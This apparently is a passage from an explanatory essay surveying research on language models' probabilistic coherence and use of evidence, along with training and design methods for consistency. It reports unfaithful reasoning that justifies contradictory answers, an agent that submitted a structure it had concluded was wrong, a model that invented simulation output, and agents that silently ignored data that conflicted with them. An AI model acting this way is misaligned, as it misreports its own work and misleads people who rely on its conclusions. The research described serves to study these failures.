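| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0 classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The position effects are small. The largest would move a probability of 50% to about 56%, and Claude Opus 5's would move it to about 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol's is indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning before answering shifted both Qwen3 and Ibis0 away from the first position by about half a deciban, which was enough to turn Ibis0's slight preference for the first position into a slight preference for later ones.

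The errors in combining opposite results are larger but harder to interpret. Under Bayes' rule, we can multiply the two separate effects only if the results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. A reader who sees two mirror-image results might reasonably doubt both experiments. The position test doesn't have this problem, because the evidence is identical in all four versions and its place in the list carries no information.

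The Ibis0 classifier, which produces a number directly instead of writing one, had the best Brier score of all the models but also the largest position effect. Its training scored each probability separately, which made it accurate but left it sensitive to order. The other two versions of Ibis0 were also trained on scores for single answers, yet they became much more consistent than the Qwen3 model they started from was when it answered without reasoning. Scoring answers individually can therefore improve consistency, but not reliably. Position effects will probably matter less in better models, at least for short lists like these.

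### Reasoning that defends both answers

A reasoning trace can make a model's answers more consistent if the model works from the facts to the answer, but less consistent if the model already leans towards an answer and writes a justification for it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. For example, a pair might ask whether one film came out later than another, then ask again with the films swapped. The correct answer is "yes" to one question in each pair and "no" to the other. Some models answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and each set of reasons looked sensible on its own.

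For example, they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered "no". When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, the same reasoning would have led to "yes". Instead the model answered "no" again, on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. It answered "no" to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts and to the second in 126 of 200.

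In other cases, a model changed the facts instead of the standard, for instance by giving the same film a different release date in each trace.

To exclude accidents, Arcuschin and colleagues collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair only if at least 15 of its 20 answers were the same and the model leaned towards that answer on similar questions. By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.49% of the pairs and DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget did so on two pairs, or 0.04%. These rates leave out milder contradictions, so the models' answers conflicted at least this often.

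The researchers propose that the wording of a question biases the model towards "yes" or "no" before it starts to reason, and they could partly detect this bias in the model's internal state at that point. They acknowledge that different wordings might instead lead a model to recall different facts. That could explain the changing release dates, but not the argument about continents, where the model recalled the same locations both times.

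*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's initial leaning on a question was weak, its reasoning trace more often failed to reflect how it arrived at its answer. A slight bias from the wording has the most influence on such questions, because little else favours either answer.

The low rates for DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that this cause shrinks as models learn to reason, but the improvement isn't steady. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself on 1.84% of pairs, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 0.45%. Longer reasoning can also lead a model to invent reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to answer some questions for lack of information when its reasoning budget was small, but with 64,000 tokens it sometimes made up grounds for an answer, and its contradiction rate rose slightly.

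### Sampling and rounding

Two users who give the same model the same prompt can get different answers, because software usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model computes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, two people who ask the same question will get opposite answers 48% of the time. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so the inconsistency comes from turning them into a single word. It should become rarer as models grow more certain of correct answers, but it will remain wherever the evidence leaves the answer uncertain.

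Setting the "temperature" to zero turns off this randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. Identical prompts can still produce different texts, because a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with the numbers 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰.

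(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, rounding removes 0.1 because it is so small next to 10²⁰. The result depends on how one groups the numbers, so computer addition violates the associativity equation that Cox's derivation of the product rule requires.

A model adds long lists of numbers to compute each token's probability. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can affect how the software groups the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines found that the same batch always gives the same result, which is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because processors finish their work in an unpredictable order.

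A large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 that he was born in "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference wasn't a contradiction, but the model continues each text from the words already in it, so later differences could be contradictions.

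Tiny rounding errors can change a token only if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that such near-ties are common in reasoning models, whose results varied more than those of other models when the batch size or the type or number of processors changed. A small difference early in the trace can grow into a different line of argument and a different answer.

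Better training doesn't change how a computer rounds, and rounding has more chances to change the output in a longer trace. Engineers can remove most of the variation by using more precise numbers or fixing the order of the additions, though this makes the model somewhat slower. With the order fixed, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But this makes a model repeat itself only when the prompt is exactly the same. It would still give 0.7 to the formal question about comfrey tea and 0.3 to the casual one.

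## Evidence that models have but do not use

A model that gives the same answer every time can still fail to use evidence in its prompt. Language models increasingly work as agents that run experiments, write code and read the results over many steps, so they collect a lot of evidence they could fail to use. If an agent's conclusion contradicts its own results, it may have disregarded a result or failed to work out what the result implied. Reminding the agent of the result should help in the first case but not in the second.

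### Results that drop out of the reasoning

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran scientific agents more than 25,000 times in eight areas, from simulating materials to identifying metals dissolved in water. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now well behind the best models.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the agent's written reasoning into a diagram for a sample of the runs. It labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and so on, and drew arrows between steps that depended on each other. In 68% of these traces, the agent gathered a result and never used it. The agent revised a hypothesis after evidence against it in only 26% of them.

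One agent had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed a structure and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured one had a signal from three. The agent inferred from this mismatch, and wrote, that the structure must be wrong. It submitted the same structure anyway, remarking in its final answer that simulations can contain errors.

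The percentages don't show how often this happens, because every tool response counts as evidence, even a list of files, and a single unneeded response can put a trace among the 68%. The rate was 82% in areas where the agent mainly followed a known procedure and 60% where it had to test hypotheses. Although Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest of the three models, its rate was 81%, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude tended to make more tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave a result unused.

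The labelling may also have inflated the rate. Claude had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure about, and it read each trace in stretches of 20 messages, so it could miss a later use of an early result. Three experts checked 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and arrows, but they seem to have judged only the arrows Claude drew, which is a weak check for missing ones.

The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Claude revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23% (one trace can contain both). The study shows that agents sometimes disregard evidence they have understood, but its headline figures are a poor estimate of how often this happens.

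### A hidden fault in a network of genes

We can tell whether an unused result mattered only if we know what it implied. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) made this possible in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* by simulating networks of 20 genes with invented names. Each network responds to three external signals and produces three measurable traits. They gave each network one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity or a signal that never switches off. An agent could run up to 31 experiments, in which it could block or boost genes, switch on signals and measure the traits. It had to name the fault before it could try to repair the network.

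Agents often repaired networks they had misdiagnosed. Claude Opus 4.6 restored healthy traits in all 20 medium-difficulty networks but identified the fault in only 55% of them. Changing a gene further along the chain can compensate for a fault even if that gene didn't cause it.

Because the researchers knew each network completely, they could simulate every experiment under every possible fault. In 43 of the 60 networks, at least one wrong fault fitted the first measurements, but an available experiment would distinguish it from the true one. In 91% of the sessions on these networks, the agent ran such an experiment before giving its diagnosis, yet only 30% of those diagnoses were right. The agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing this evidence, so it didn't come too late to use. Within each model, sessions with more experiments were no more successful, so a lack of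 effort doesn't explain the failures either.

These figures still don't show that the agents disregarded evidence. In some networks, several wrong faults fit the results, and an experiment that excludes one may not exclude the others. Unlike the agents, the researchers also knew how the genes were connected.

The researchers therefore gave seven models the evidence directly, in a series of tests that offered less and less help. In the easiest test, a model read about two possible faults, the measurement each one predicts, and the actual measurement. Six models answered all 69 items correctly, and DeepSeek V3 answered 97% correctly. When the researchers assigned the models a hypothesis that the result contradicted, the models abandoned it at least 94% of the time.

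Next, the models read the full record of a real session on each of the 43 networks, usually with about 22 experiments. The question came in three versions. The first named two possible faults and listed the result each would produce in every experiment. The second named only the faults, and the third just asked what the fault was. The table gives the share of correct answers in each version and in the model's own live sessions on the same networks.

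| Model | Faults and predictions given | Only faults given | Neither given | Own live session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

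The row for Opus 4.6 comes close to the test that separates Jane from someone who has set a fact aside, because 42 of the 43 records came from Opus's own sessions. Rereading the whole record reminded Opus of everything it had seen, but its accuracy stayed at 58%. Naming two faults raised this to 65%, and also stating the results each would give raised it to 100%. Most of its failures were therefore failures of inference. It had the results and could find the decisive one, but it couldn't work out what each fault would have produced.

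Deriving those predictions is much harder than comparing them with a measurement, because a model must first infer from the record how the genes affect one another. Most of the records contain enough information for this, since Qwen 3.5 named the exact fault in 77% of them without help.

Qwen chose correctly between two named faults only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. This is strange, because anyone who can name a fault can also pick it out of a pair. With 43 networks, chance may explain part of the gap between naming and choosing, but the rest looks like a failure of path independence.

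The models also drew conclusions from uninformative measurements. On 43 further items, the measurements predicted by the two faults differed by less than the noise. The models recognised this in only 30% to 53% of cases and otherwise usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result. When they started with an assigned hypothesis, they abandoned it after such a result in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases.

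Gogleva and colleagues describe a session in which an agent appeared to disregard evidence, though that evidence was inconclusive. The agent suspected a gene called G008 and tested it in three ways. Each measurement was closer to what the true fault predicted, but none met the researchers' threshold for telling the two faults apart. Fourteen experiments later, the agent still named G008. It ran a decisive experiment only after committing to that diagnosis, and the result was 0.60 rather than the 0.79 the diagnosis predicted.

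Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of sessions in which they had both raised and lowered the faulty gene's activity, compared with 4% of sessions in which they had changed it in only one direction. Testing both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret, or agents that already suspect that gene may test it more thoroughly.

### Updating when every probability is given

The belief-updating experiments in *From Prompts to Posteriors* remove the difficulty that made the models fail on the gene networks. The model receives the possible hypotheses, their starting probabilities, and a formula for the probability of each result under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then determines the correct answer, which the researchers can compare with the model's.

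The hypotheses are types of invented protein. In a small example there are four, all equally likely, and an instrument gives a reading of −1.466. Readings for a protein called Xylocorein follow a bell curve centred on −0.78, which gives this reading a probability density of 0.354. For Nebulase the curve is centred on 0.94 and the density is 0.012. The other two proteins almost never produce such a reading. The probability of Xylocorein is therefore

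0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) = 0.967

Without reasoning, Google's Gemma 4 gave Xylocorein a probability of 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly but treated the reading as favouring Xylocorein by less than 2 to 1, when the true ratio is 29 to 1. With reasoning, it worked through the densities and gave Xylocorein the correct probability, 0.967.

This pattern held in the full experiment, with eight proteins and up to six measurements. The researchers compared each model with an ideal Bayesian that chose its own measurements. Without reasoning, all five models they tested gave the true protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 kept up with the ideal Bayesian throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors or answers cut off by the length limit, and models often used thousands of tokens to check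 a result that was already correct.

In a harder version, a protein's properties depend on one another in a way that leaves no formula for the probabilities, so one has to estimate them by drawing many random samples on a computer. The researchers gave this version to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows its answers after two measurements in an example with four proteins.

| Protein | Correct probability | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with simulation forbidden | Reasoning and code |
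|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, Gemini set up the problem correctly and recognized that a simulation was needed. It had no way to run one, so it wrote as if it had and invented the output. It based its answer on results that didn't exist, which is the reverse of disregarding evidence. Gemma 4 went straight to a rough approximation without inventing a simulation.

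When instructed not to use simulation, Gemini replaced ranges of possible values with their averages and concluded that two proteins were impossible. Later evidence can't undo this mistake, because a probability of zero stays at zero however it is updated. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers nearly matched the exact ones. Over the whole experiment, it did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

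### How much the task leaves open

Models updated almost perfectly in the protein experiments, which provided the hypotheses and a way to calculate their predictions. In the gene experiments, they misdiagnosed most faults. But they were right 88% to 100% of the time on the gene records that came with predictions, which were the closest equivalent to the protein experiments. Their accuracy fell when they had to build a picture of the network themselves.

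*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on a game of twenty questions, in which a model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model came up with both the animals and the questions. There was no outside reference for its probabilities, so the researchers calculated what they should be from the model's own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Without reasoning, the models soon drifted away from the calculated probabilities. Reasoning reduced the drift but didn't remove it, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

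The studies also differ in computing resources. On the gene records, a model had 1,024 tokens for its whole answer, was asked to "reason briefly", and could not run code. The protein experiments show that long calculations and code can turn a wild guess into a nearly exact answer. Some of the failures on the gene records may therefore come from too little computation, and might disappear if the same models could write a program that fits a network to the measurements. Nobody has run that comparison yet, so it is too early to treat these failures as a lasting limit.

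In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents*, Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4o, an open task in which they had to discover a hidden formula by choosing values for three to five variables and observing the result. The models rarely succeeded. They did better when told to change one variable at a time and to say what each observation showed. But the guided version also told a model whether its hypothesis was correct. That is new evidence, so the improvement doesn't show that the models became better at using the evidence they already had.

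The agent that rejected a molecule and then submitted it had one hypothesis and had already compared the prediction with the measurement. The openness of the task therefore doesn't explain the submission, and more computing power wouldn't obviously have helped.

### Evidence against what a model already knows

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) provides the clearest sign that recent models disregard evidence. Zhang and Li gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, along with the data needed to answer them. They then altered the data and asked again. In one version they removed the evidence for the right answer, and in another they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They checked each change with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

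With the original data, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 were right 95% of the time. With no data, they were still right 83% of the time, because they could rely on what they had learned in training. When the data was reversed to favor a different option, the agents switched to that option in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra followed the reversed data in 65% and 63% of runs, respectively.

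An agent isn't necessarily wrong to keep its answer when new data conflict with it. What it learned in training is also evidence, so under the total evidence requirement it must still take this into account. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a certain gene marks a certain kind of cell, and the data are 20 times as likely if another gene does. Its odds fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, so it should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 83%. It should also mention the conflict, but in most runs where the agent kept its old answer, it never did.

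Whether the textbook is relevant also depends on the question. The file screens off the textbook when the question is which gene is most active in these cells, just as the laboratory's result screened off the nurse's report, but the textbook still counts when the question is about the biology of such cells in general. Distrust of implausible data explains only a little of the agents' behaviour, since they followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells, in only 67% of runs.

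To find out whether the agents had failed to analyse the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes, so that the agents had the same evidence but could no longer recognise the genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with the original data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could draw the inference, and their failures to act on it came mostly when they thought they already knew the answer. Removing the names also removed other clues about the biology, which may account for part of the change.

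When evidence was missing, the format of the test caused many of the agents' apparent failures. After Zhang and Li removed a gene called PECAM1 from one file, an agent noticed it was gone and chose it anyway as "the only option left". It had to pick one of the options, and its guess was reasonable. The Claude agents stated in only 35% of runs on such files that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in most of those runs they still gave the original answer. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the rate at which agents gave the original answer.

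Models with more knowledge may be more likely to disregard evidence in this way. On the original data, Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of the five models, and Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly. When the evidence was reversed, Haiku 4.5 followed it most often, in 72% of runs, and Sonnet 5 least often, in 52%. With only five models, this pattern could be due to chance.

When a question has no familiar answer, recent models tend to overreact to evidence instead. Igoe and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol published biological results one at a time and recorded how much each result changed their probabilities. Both models updated in the right direction on average, but too far. The older Qwen3, run without reasoning, did worst, with updates about eight times too large in decibans. When it multiplied its odds by 10, it should have multiplied them by about 1.35.

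Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, but their Brier scores were no better than those of a forecaster who always says 50%. Their probabilities were usually too low, whatever the evidence. The models also considered the results but misjudged how relevant they were. When asked how a drug affects a gene, every model gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work in the same way, and Opus 5 preferred broad summaries of a drug's effects to specific measurements.

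## Ways to make a model more consistent

A developer can remove some contradictions from a model's answers without changing the model. Asking all the related questions in a single prompt often works, but in practice different people ask them in separate conversations. Other methods correct the answers afterwards, train the model to give consistent answers, or start from a different design intended to produce a single set of probabilities.

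### Voting

The simplest correction is to ask each question many times and take the average or most common answer. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tested this on 390 case files, short sets of facts and rules about matters such as schedules and access permissions. Each file comes with about five related questions, and for each question the model has to decide whether the file proves a statement, refutes it or leaves it open. The answers are consistent if they can all be true together with the file's facts and rules.

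When DeepSeek-R1 answered each question once, 56% of its sets were consistent. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised this only to 63%, although the share of correct answers rose from 80% to 86%. Voting makes each answer steadier but doesn't compare the answers to different questions. It can even create a contradiction. Suppose a model answers three questions about a meeting three times:

| | In the morning? | In Room 1? | In Room 1 in the morning? |
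|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | yes | yes | yes |
| Second attempt | yes | no | no |
| Third attempt | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every attempt is consistent, but the majority answers are not.

### Repair with a logic solver

Salla and colleagues therefore check the answers against each other with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true. Suppose Room 1 holds ten people and the case file forbids exceeding that number. Six people will attend meeting A in this room and seven will attend meeting B. The model answers that the two meetings can overlap, and later that the room's capacity is always respected. The method works as follows:

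1. After each answer, the model translates it into a logical statement, such as "A and B overlap". If the answer is "unknown", there is no statement to add.
2. The solver checks whether the new statement can be true together with the case file and the earlier statements.
3. If it can't, the solver picks out a small group of statements that conflict. In the example, these are the claims about overlap and capacity.
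4. The model sees this group and proposes a correction, which the solver checks. Among the corrections that work, the program prefers the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. After two failed attempts, it changes the latest answer to "unknown".

In the example, the correction withdraws the claim that the meetings can overlap.

For DeepSeek-R1, checking alone raised the share of consistent sets from 56% to 88%, and repair raised it to 94%. Accuracy with repair was 85%, one point lower than with voting. But repair took 1.55 times as long as answering once, while voting took 2.75 times as long. The four other models that Salla and colleagues tested in full improved by similar amounts.

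The rise in consistency is unsurprising, since the solver enforces the property that the score measures. A model could score 100% by answering "unknown" to everything, but here the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed and accuracy rose. Translation into logic is a more serious limit. In a manual check, about 93% of the logical statements correctly expressed the model's answer. The benchmark also supplies a formal version of every case file, whereas someone would first have to translate a contract or a patient's notes.

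Preferring earlier answers can also make the final answers depend on the order of the questions. If two answers conflict and the file doesn't show which is wrong, the method tends to keep the one the model gave first. It therefore removes contradictions without guaranteeing path independence.

A program can repair probabilities in a similar way, by moving them to the nearest coherent set. Dragonevskiy tried this on the answers of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Reconciling the probabilities of claims and their negations raised the share of answers on the right side of 50% from 52.7% to 61.2%, but reconciling two wordings of the same claim lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%.

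Such a correction provably improves the Brier score whatever the facts are, but it can still make yes-or-no answers less accurate. Suppose a claim is true, and the model gives it a probability of 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in the other. Averaging gives 0.45 for both. The Brier score, summed over the two wordings, improves from 0.625 to 0.605, but anyone who needs a yes or a no now gets the wrong answer from both wordings instead of just one.

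### Resampling linked answers

Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, use the model itself to make its answers consistent with each other. They adapt Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that draws samples from a complicated probability distribution by changing one quantity at a time.

Suppose a model has to judge three claims: that Polaris is the brightest star in the night sky, that the North Star is, and that Sirius is. Polaris and the North Star are the same star, and at most one star can be the brightest. The procedure has four steps:

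1. The model judges all the claims once. Say it answers "true" for Polaris, "false" for the North Star and "true" for Sirius.
2. The program picks one claim at random, say the one about Polaris, and deletes its answer.
3. It lists the other claims and their current answers in random order, and draws a new answer for Polaris from the model's token probabilities. The other two answers both count against Polaris, so the new answer will probably be "false".
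4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, discards the early rounds and collects answers from the later ones.

Shuffling the list in every round keeps any fixed order from influencing the result.

The model's probabilities may not fit together even in this form. Suppose it gives Polaris the same answer as the North Star 90% of the time when it sees the answer for the North Star, but matches the North Star to Polaris only 60% of the time when it sees the answer for Polaris. No single distribution fits both figures, because the two answers would have to match 90% of the time and also 60% of the time. If the program updates each claim half the time, the answers match after a step with probability

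½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75

The procedure converges to this compromise. More generally, as long as every answer always has a nonzero probability, the long-run frequencies approach a single distribution, whatever the starting answers. Probabilities calculated from that distribution are coherent, but the answers from any one round can still contradict each other, as they do a quarter of the time in this example.

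Choi and colleagues tested the method on batches of up to 64 claims. In one test, the model OLMo-3-32B judged answers to questions that often mislead people. It was right 61% of the time when it judged each claim alone, 71% when it went through 64 claims once in random order, and 78% with resampling. In a test of answers to school mathematics problems, the figures were 60%, 80% and 87%. With batches of only four claims, resampling did slightly worse than a single pass on the misleading questions.

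These figures measure accuracy, and Choi and colleagues did not count contradictions. Part of the gain may come from having many examples of the task in the prompt, since many claims in a batch have no logical link to each other. The models were also small, and the method requires many queries. Resampling can spread a mistake as easily as a correct answer. If a model assigns high probability to the claim that Polaris is the brightest star, resampling will tend to change its answer about the North Star to match.

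### Scoring groups of answers

All these corrections leave the model as it was, so the next user starts with the same contradictions. Ordinary training scores each answer alone, and Pres and colleagues propose adding a term that scores several answers together. Let *φ* be 0 if the model's answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ to the prompts *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ are consistent, and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises

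ordinary objective + *λ* × average of *φ*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)

The number *λ* determines how much consistency counts. In the earlier example, one user got the answer that a bridge opened in 1931, and another that it opened after the Second World War. This pair of answers gets −1, even if the program doesn't have the correct date. A stricter version allows only models that satisfy the consistency requirement exactly. Another version finds the nearest consistent set of answers and trains the model towards it.

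To use the objective, a developer specifies which prompts belong together and how their answers should relate. For example, two wordings of one question should get the same answer, and a claim and its negation should get opposite answers. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to translations. Its example is a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital in English but Sydney in Swahili.

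The group can also include a model's description of itself. For instance, training can compare the model's stated chance of answering a question correctly with how often it answers correctly over many attempts. Training can also test a reasoning trace by changing a fact in the prompt that is decisive according to the trace, then checking whether the answer changes as the trace implies.

One objection is that this only moves the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which answers should agree. Pres and colleagues reply that recognising a contradiction is easier than writing a consistent set of answers, and that language models can do much of the checking. This reply is plausible for translations and negations, but less so for sycophancy, where they would require the same answer whatever opinion the user expresses. A user's opinion is sometimes evidence, and a model that had to ignore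 it would then violate the total evidence requirement.

A second difficulty is that *φ* doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are true. A model that tells everyone the bridge opened in 1950 gets a perfect consistency score, and so does one that always says it can't be sure. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the ordinary objective alongside the new one. They argue for a research programme and don't test the combined objective.

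### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy has tested an objective of this kind, using a bookmaker's guaranteed profit as the penalty. In each training step, the model gives probabilities for a claim and its negation, and for the same claim posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. A program calculates the highest guaranteed profit per unit staked from betting on each pair. Training pushes the model to reduce this profit while it learns the correct answers to factual questions.

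The bettor considers only pairs of statements, so it runs quickly, but it enforces only the lowest level of coherence. It has to compare formats because ordinary training can leave a model inconsistent across them, as the example of the two gardening writers showed.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on material excluded from training. The "chains" are questions that combine several comparisons, such as "If Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cai, is Ana older than Cai?"

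| Training | Profit from negations | Profit across formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Correct answers only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Correct answers and bettor | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Correct answers, bettor and truth term | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

Training on correct answers alone made the model much more accurate but no more coherent. Adding the bettor nearly eliminated the profit from negations, but two of the four runs collapsed into uninformative or confidently wrong answers, and their accuracy on chains fell to chance. The model was still learning correct answers to the factual questions, but nothing in the training pushed the probabilities in the bets to be accurate.

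Dragonevskiy then added a term that penalises the squared distance between the model's probability and the truth when a claim in the bets is known to be true or false. He also reduced the weight of the bettor's profit and kept the best version of the model from each run. Eight of ten runs then met his standard for stability, and another narrowly missed it. Four more runs with the bettor's profit at its original weight were also accurate, so the smaller weight alone doesn't explain the improvement.

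Without the bettor, the truth term reduced the profit from negations to 0.118 but did not reduce the profit across formats. This makes sense because errors in the two formats don't have to match, and only the bettor compares them. Coherence also improved on a kind of question not used in training, in which a third comparison follows from two others, so the model learned something more general than how to answer the trained pairs.

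The method worked on a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini, and less reliably on Qwen2.5-7B, where one of four runs collapsed. Reducing the bettor's weight or strengthening the truth term prevented the collapse in four further runs, which is too few to be sure. All these experiments used claims from simple templates with a known logical structure. To go beyond such templates, the bettor would have to find contradictions by itself. As a first step, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to choose between real contradictions and decoys that look similar but allow no guaranteed profit. It learned to place 75% of its bets on the real ones, up from about 50%. That is promising but still far from finding contradictions in ordinary text.

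### Learning from an ideal Bayesian

Instead of comparing a model's finished answers, training can also teach it how to respond to evidence. In 2026, Qiu and colleagues did this with a task in which a model recommends flights. In each of five rounds, a user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model has to infer from the earlier choices how much the user cares about each feature. The researchers trained one copy of the model on the flights the user chose, and another on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian program, including those that turned out to be wrong.

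A follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), compared the two copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the ideal Bayesian program's recommendations made the same choice as that program 84% of the time, against 69% for the copy trained on the user's choices. Without either kind of training, the model did about as well as guessing.

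Training a model on the Bayesian's recommendations, even mistaken ones, works better than training it on correct answers, probably because the evidence in early rounds often doesn't determine what the user will choose. Suppose a user has picked one flight that was both cheap and early. The user might care about price or about time, and their next choice will reveal which, but the model couldn't have worked that out from the prompt. The Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the available evidence, so the model can learn the rule behind it.

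The copies also made different kinds of mistakes. When the Bayesian-trained copy chose wrongly, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal program's second choice and 17% to its last. The other copy's averages were 48% and 26%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then shuffled the first four rounds, which shouldn't affect the final recommendation. Neither copy's rate of agreement with the ideal program changed significantly. This is encouraging, but the copy trained on the user's choices did as well as the one with Bayesian training, so the result is no reason to credit that training. The comparison also uses overall agreement, which could stay the same if a model changed some of its recommendations for the better and others for the worse.

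The researchers also looked inside the models for beliefs about the user. Simple statistical tests could recover the ideal program's probabilities from the middle layers of both copies, but more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. When Tsvilodub and colleagues altered that copy's internal state to represent a different belief, its recommendations partly followed. So this training seems to produce something like the register of plausibilities that Jaynes imagined, at least for a few preferences about flights. This task has a fixed list of possible preferences and an ideal answer that a program can calculate, but for most questions people ask, nobody can calculate an ideal answer to train on.

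### One posterior by design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a design in which the goal of the whole system is a single set of Bayesian probabilities. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the work at LawZero, a non-profit he founded.

The core of the system is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement *y* is, given a context *x*. Its target is

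*P*ₙ(*y*|*x*) = *P*₀(*y*|*x*, *D*ₙ)

where *P*₀ is a prior over possible explanations of the world and *D*ₙ is the full set of training data. If the predictor reached this target exactly, its answers would be coherent and would take all of *D*ₙ into account, so it would meet both of Jaynes's requirements relative to that prior and those data.

Unlike in ordinary language model training, a program first labels every item in the training data as either a fact or something that somebody said. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements count as facts. The sentence "comfrey tea keeps aphids away" would become "a gardening writer claimed in 2019 that comfrey tea keeps aphids away". It is certain that the writer made this claim, but the claim itself remains a separate, hidden statement, and the predictor has to give it a probability.

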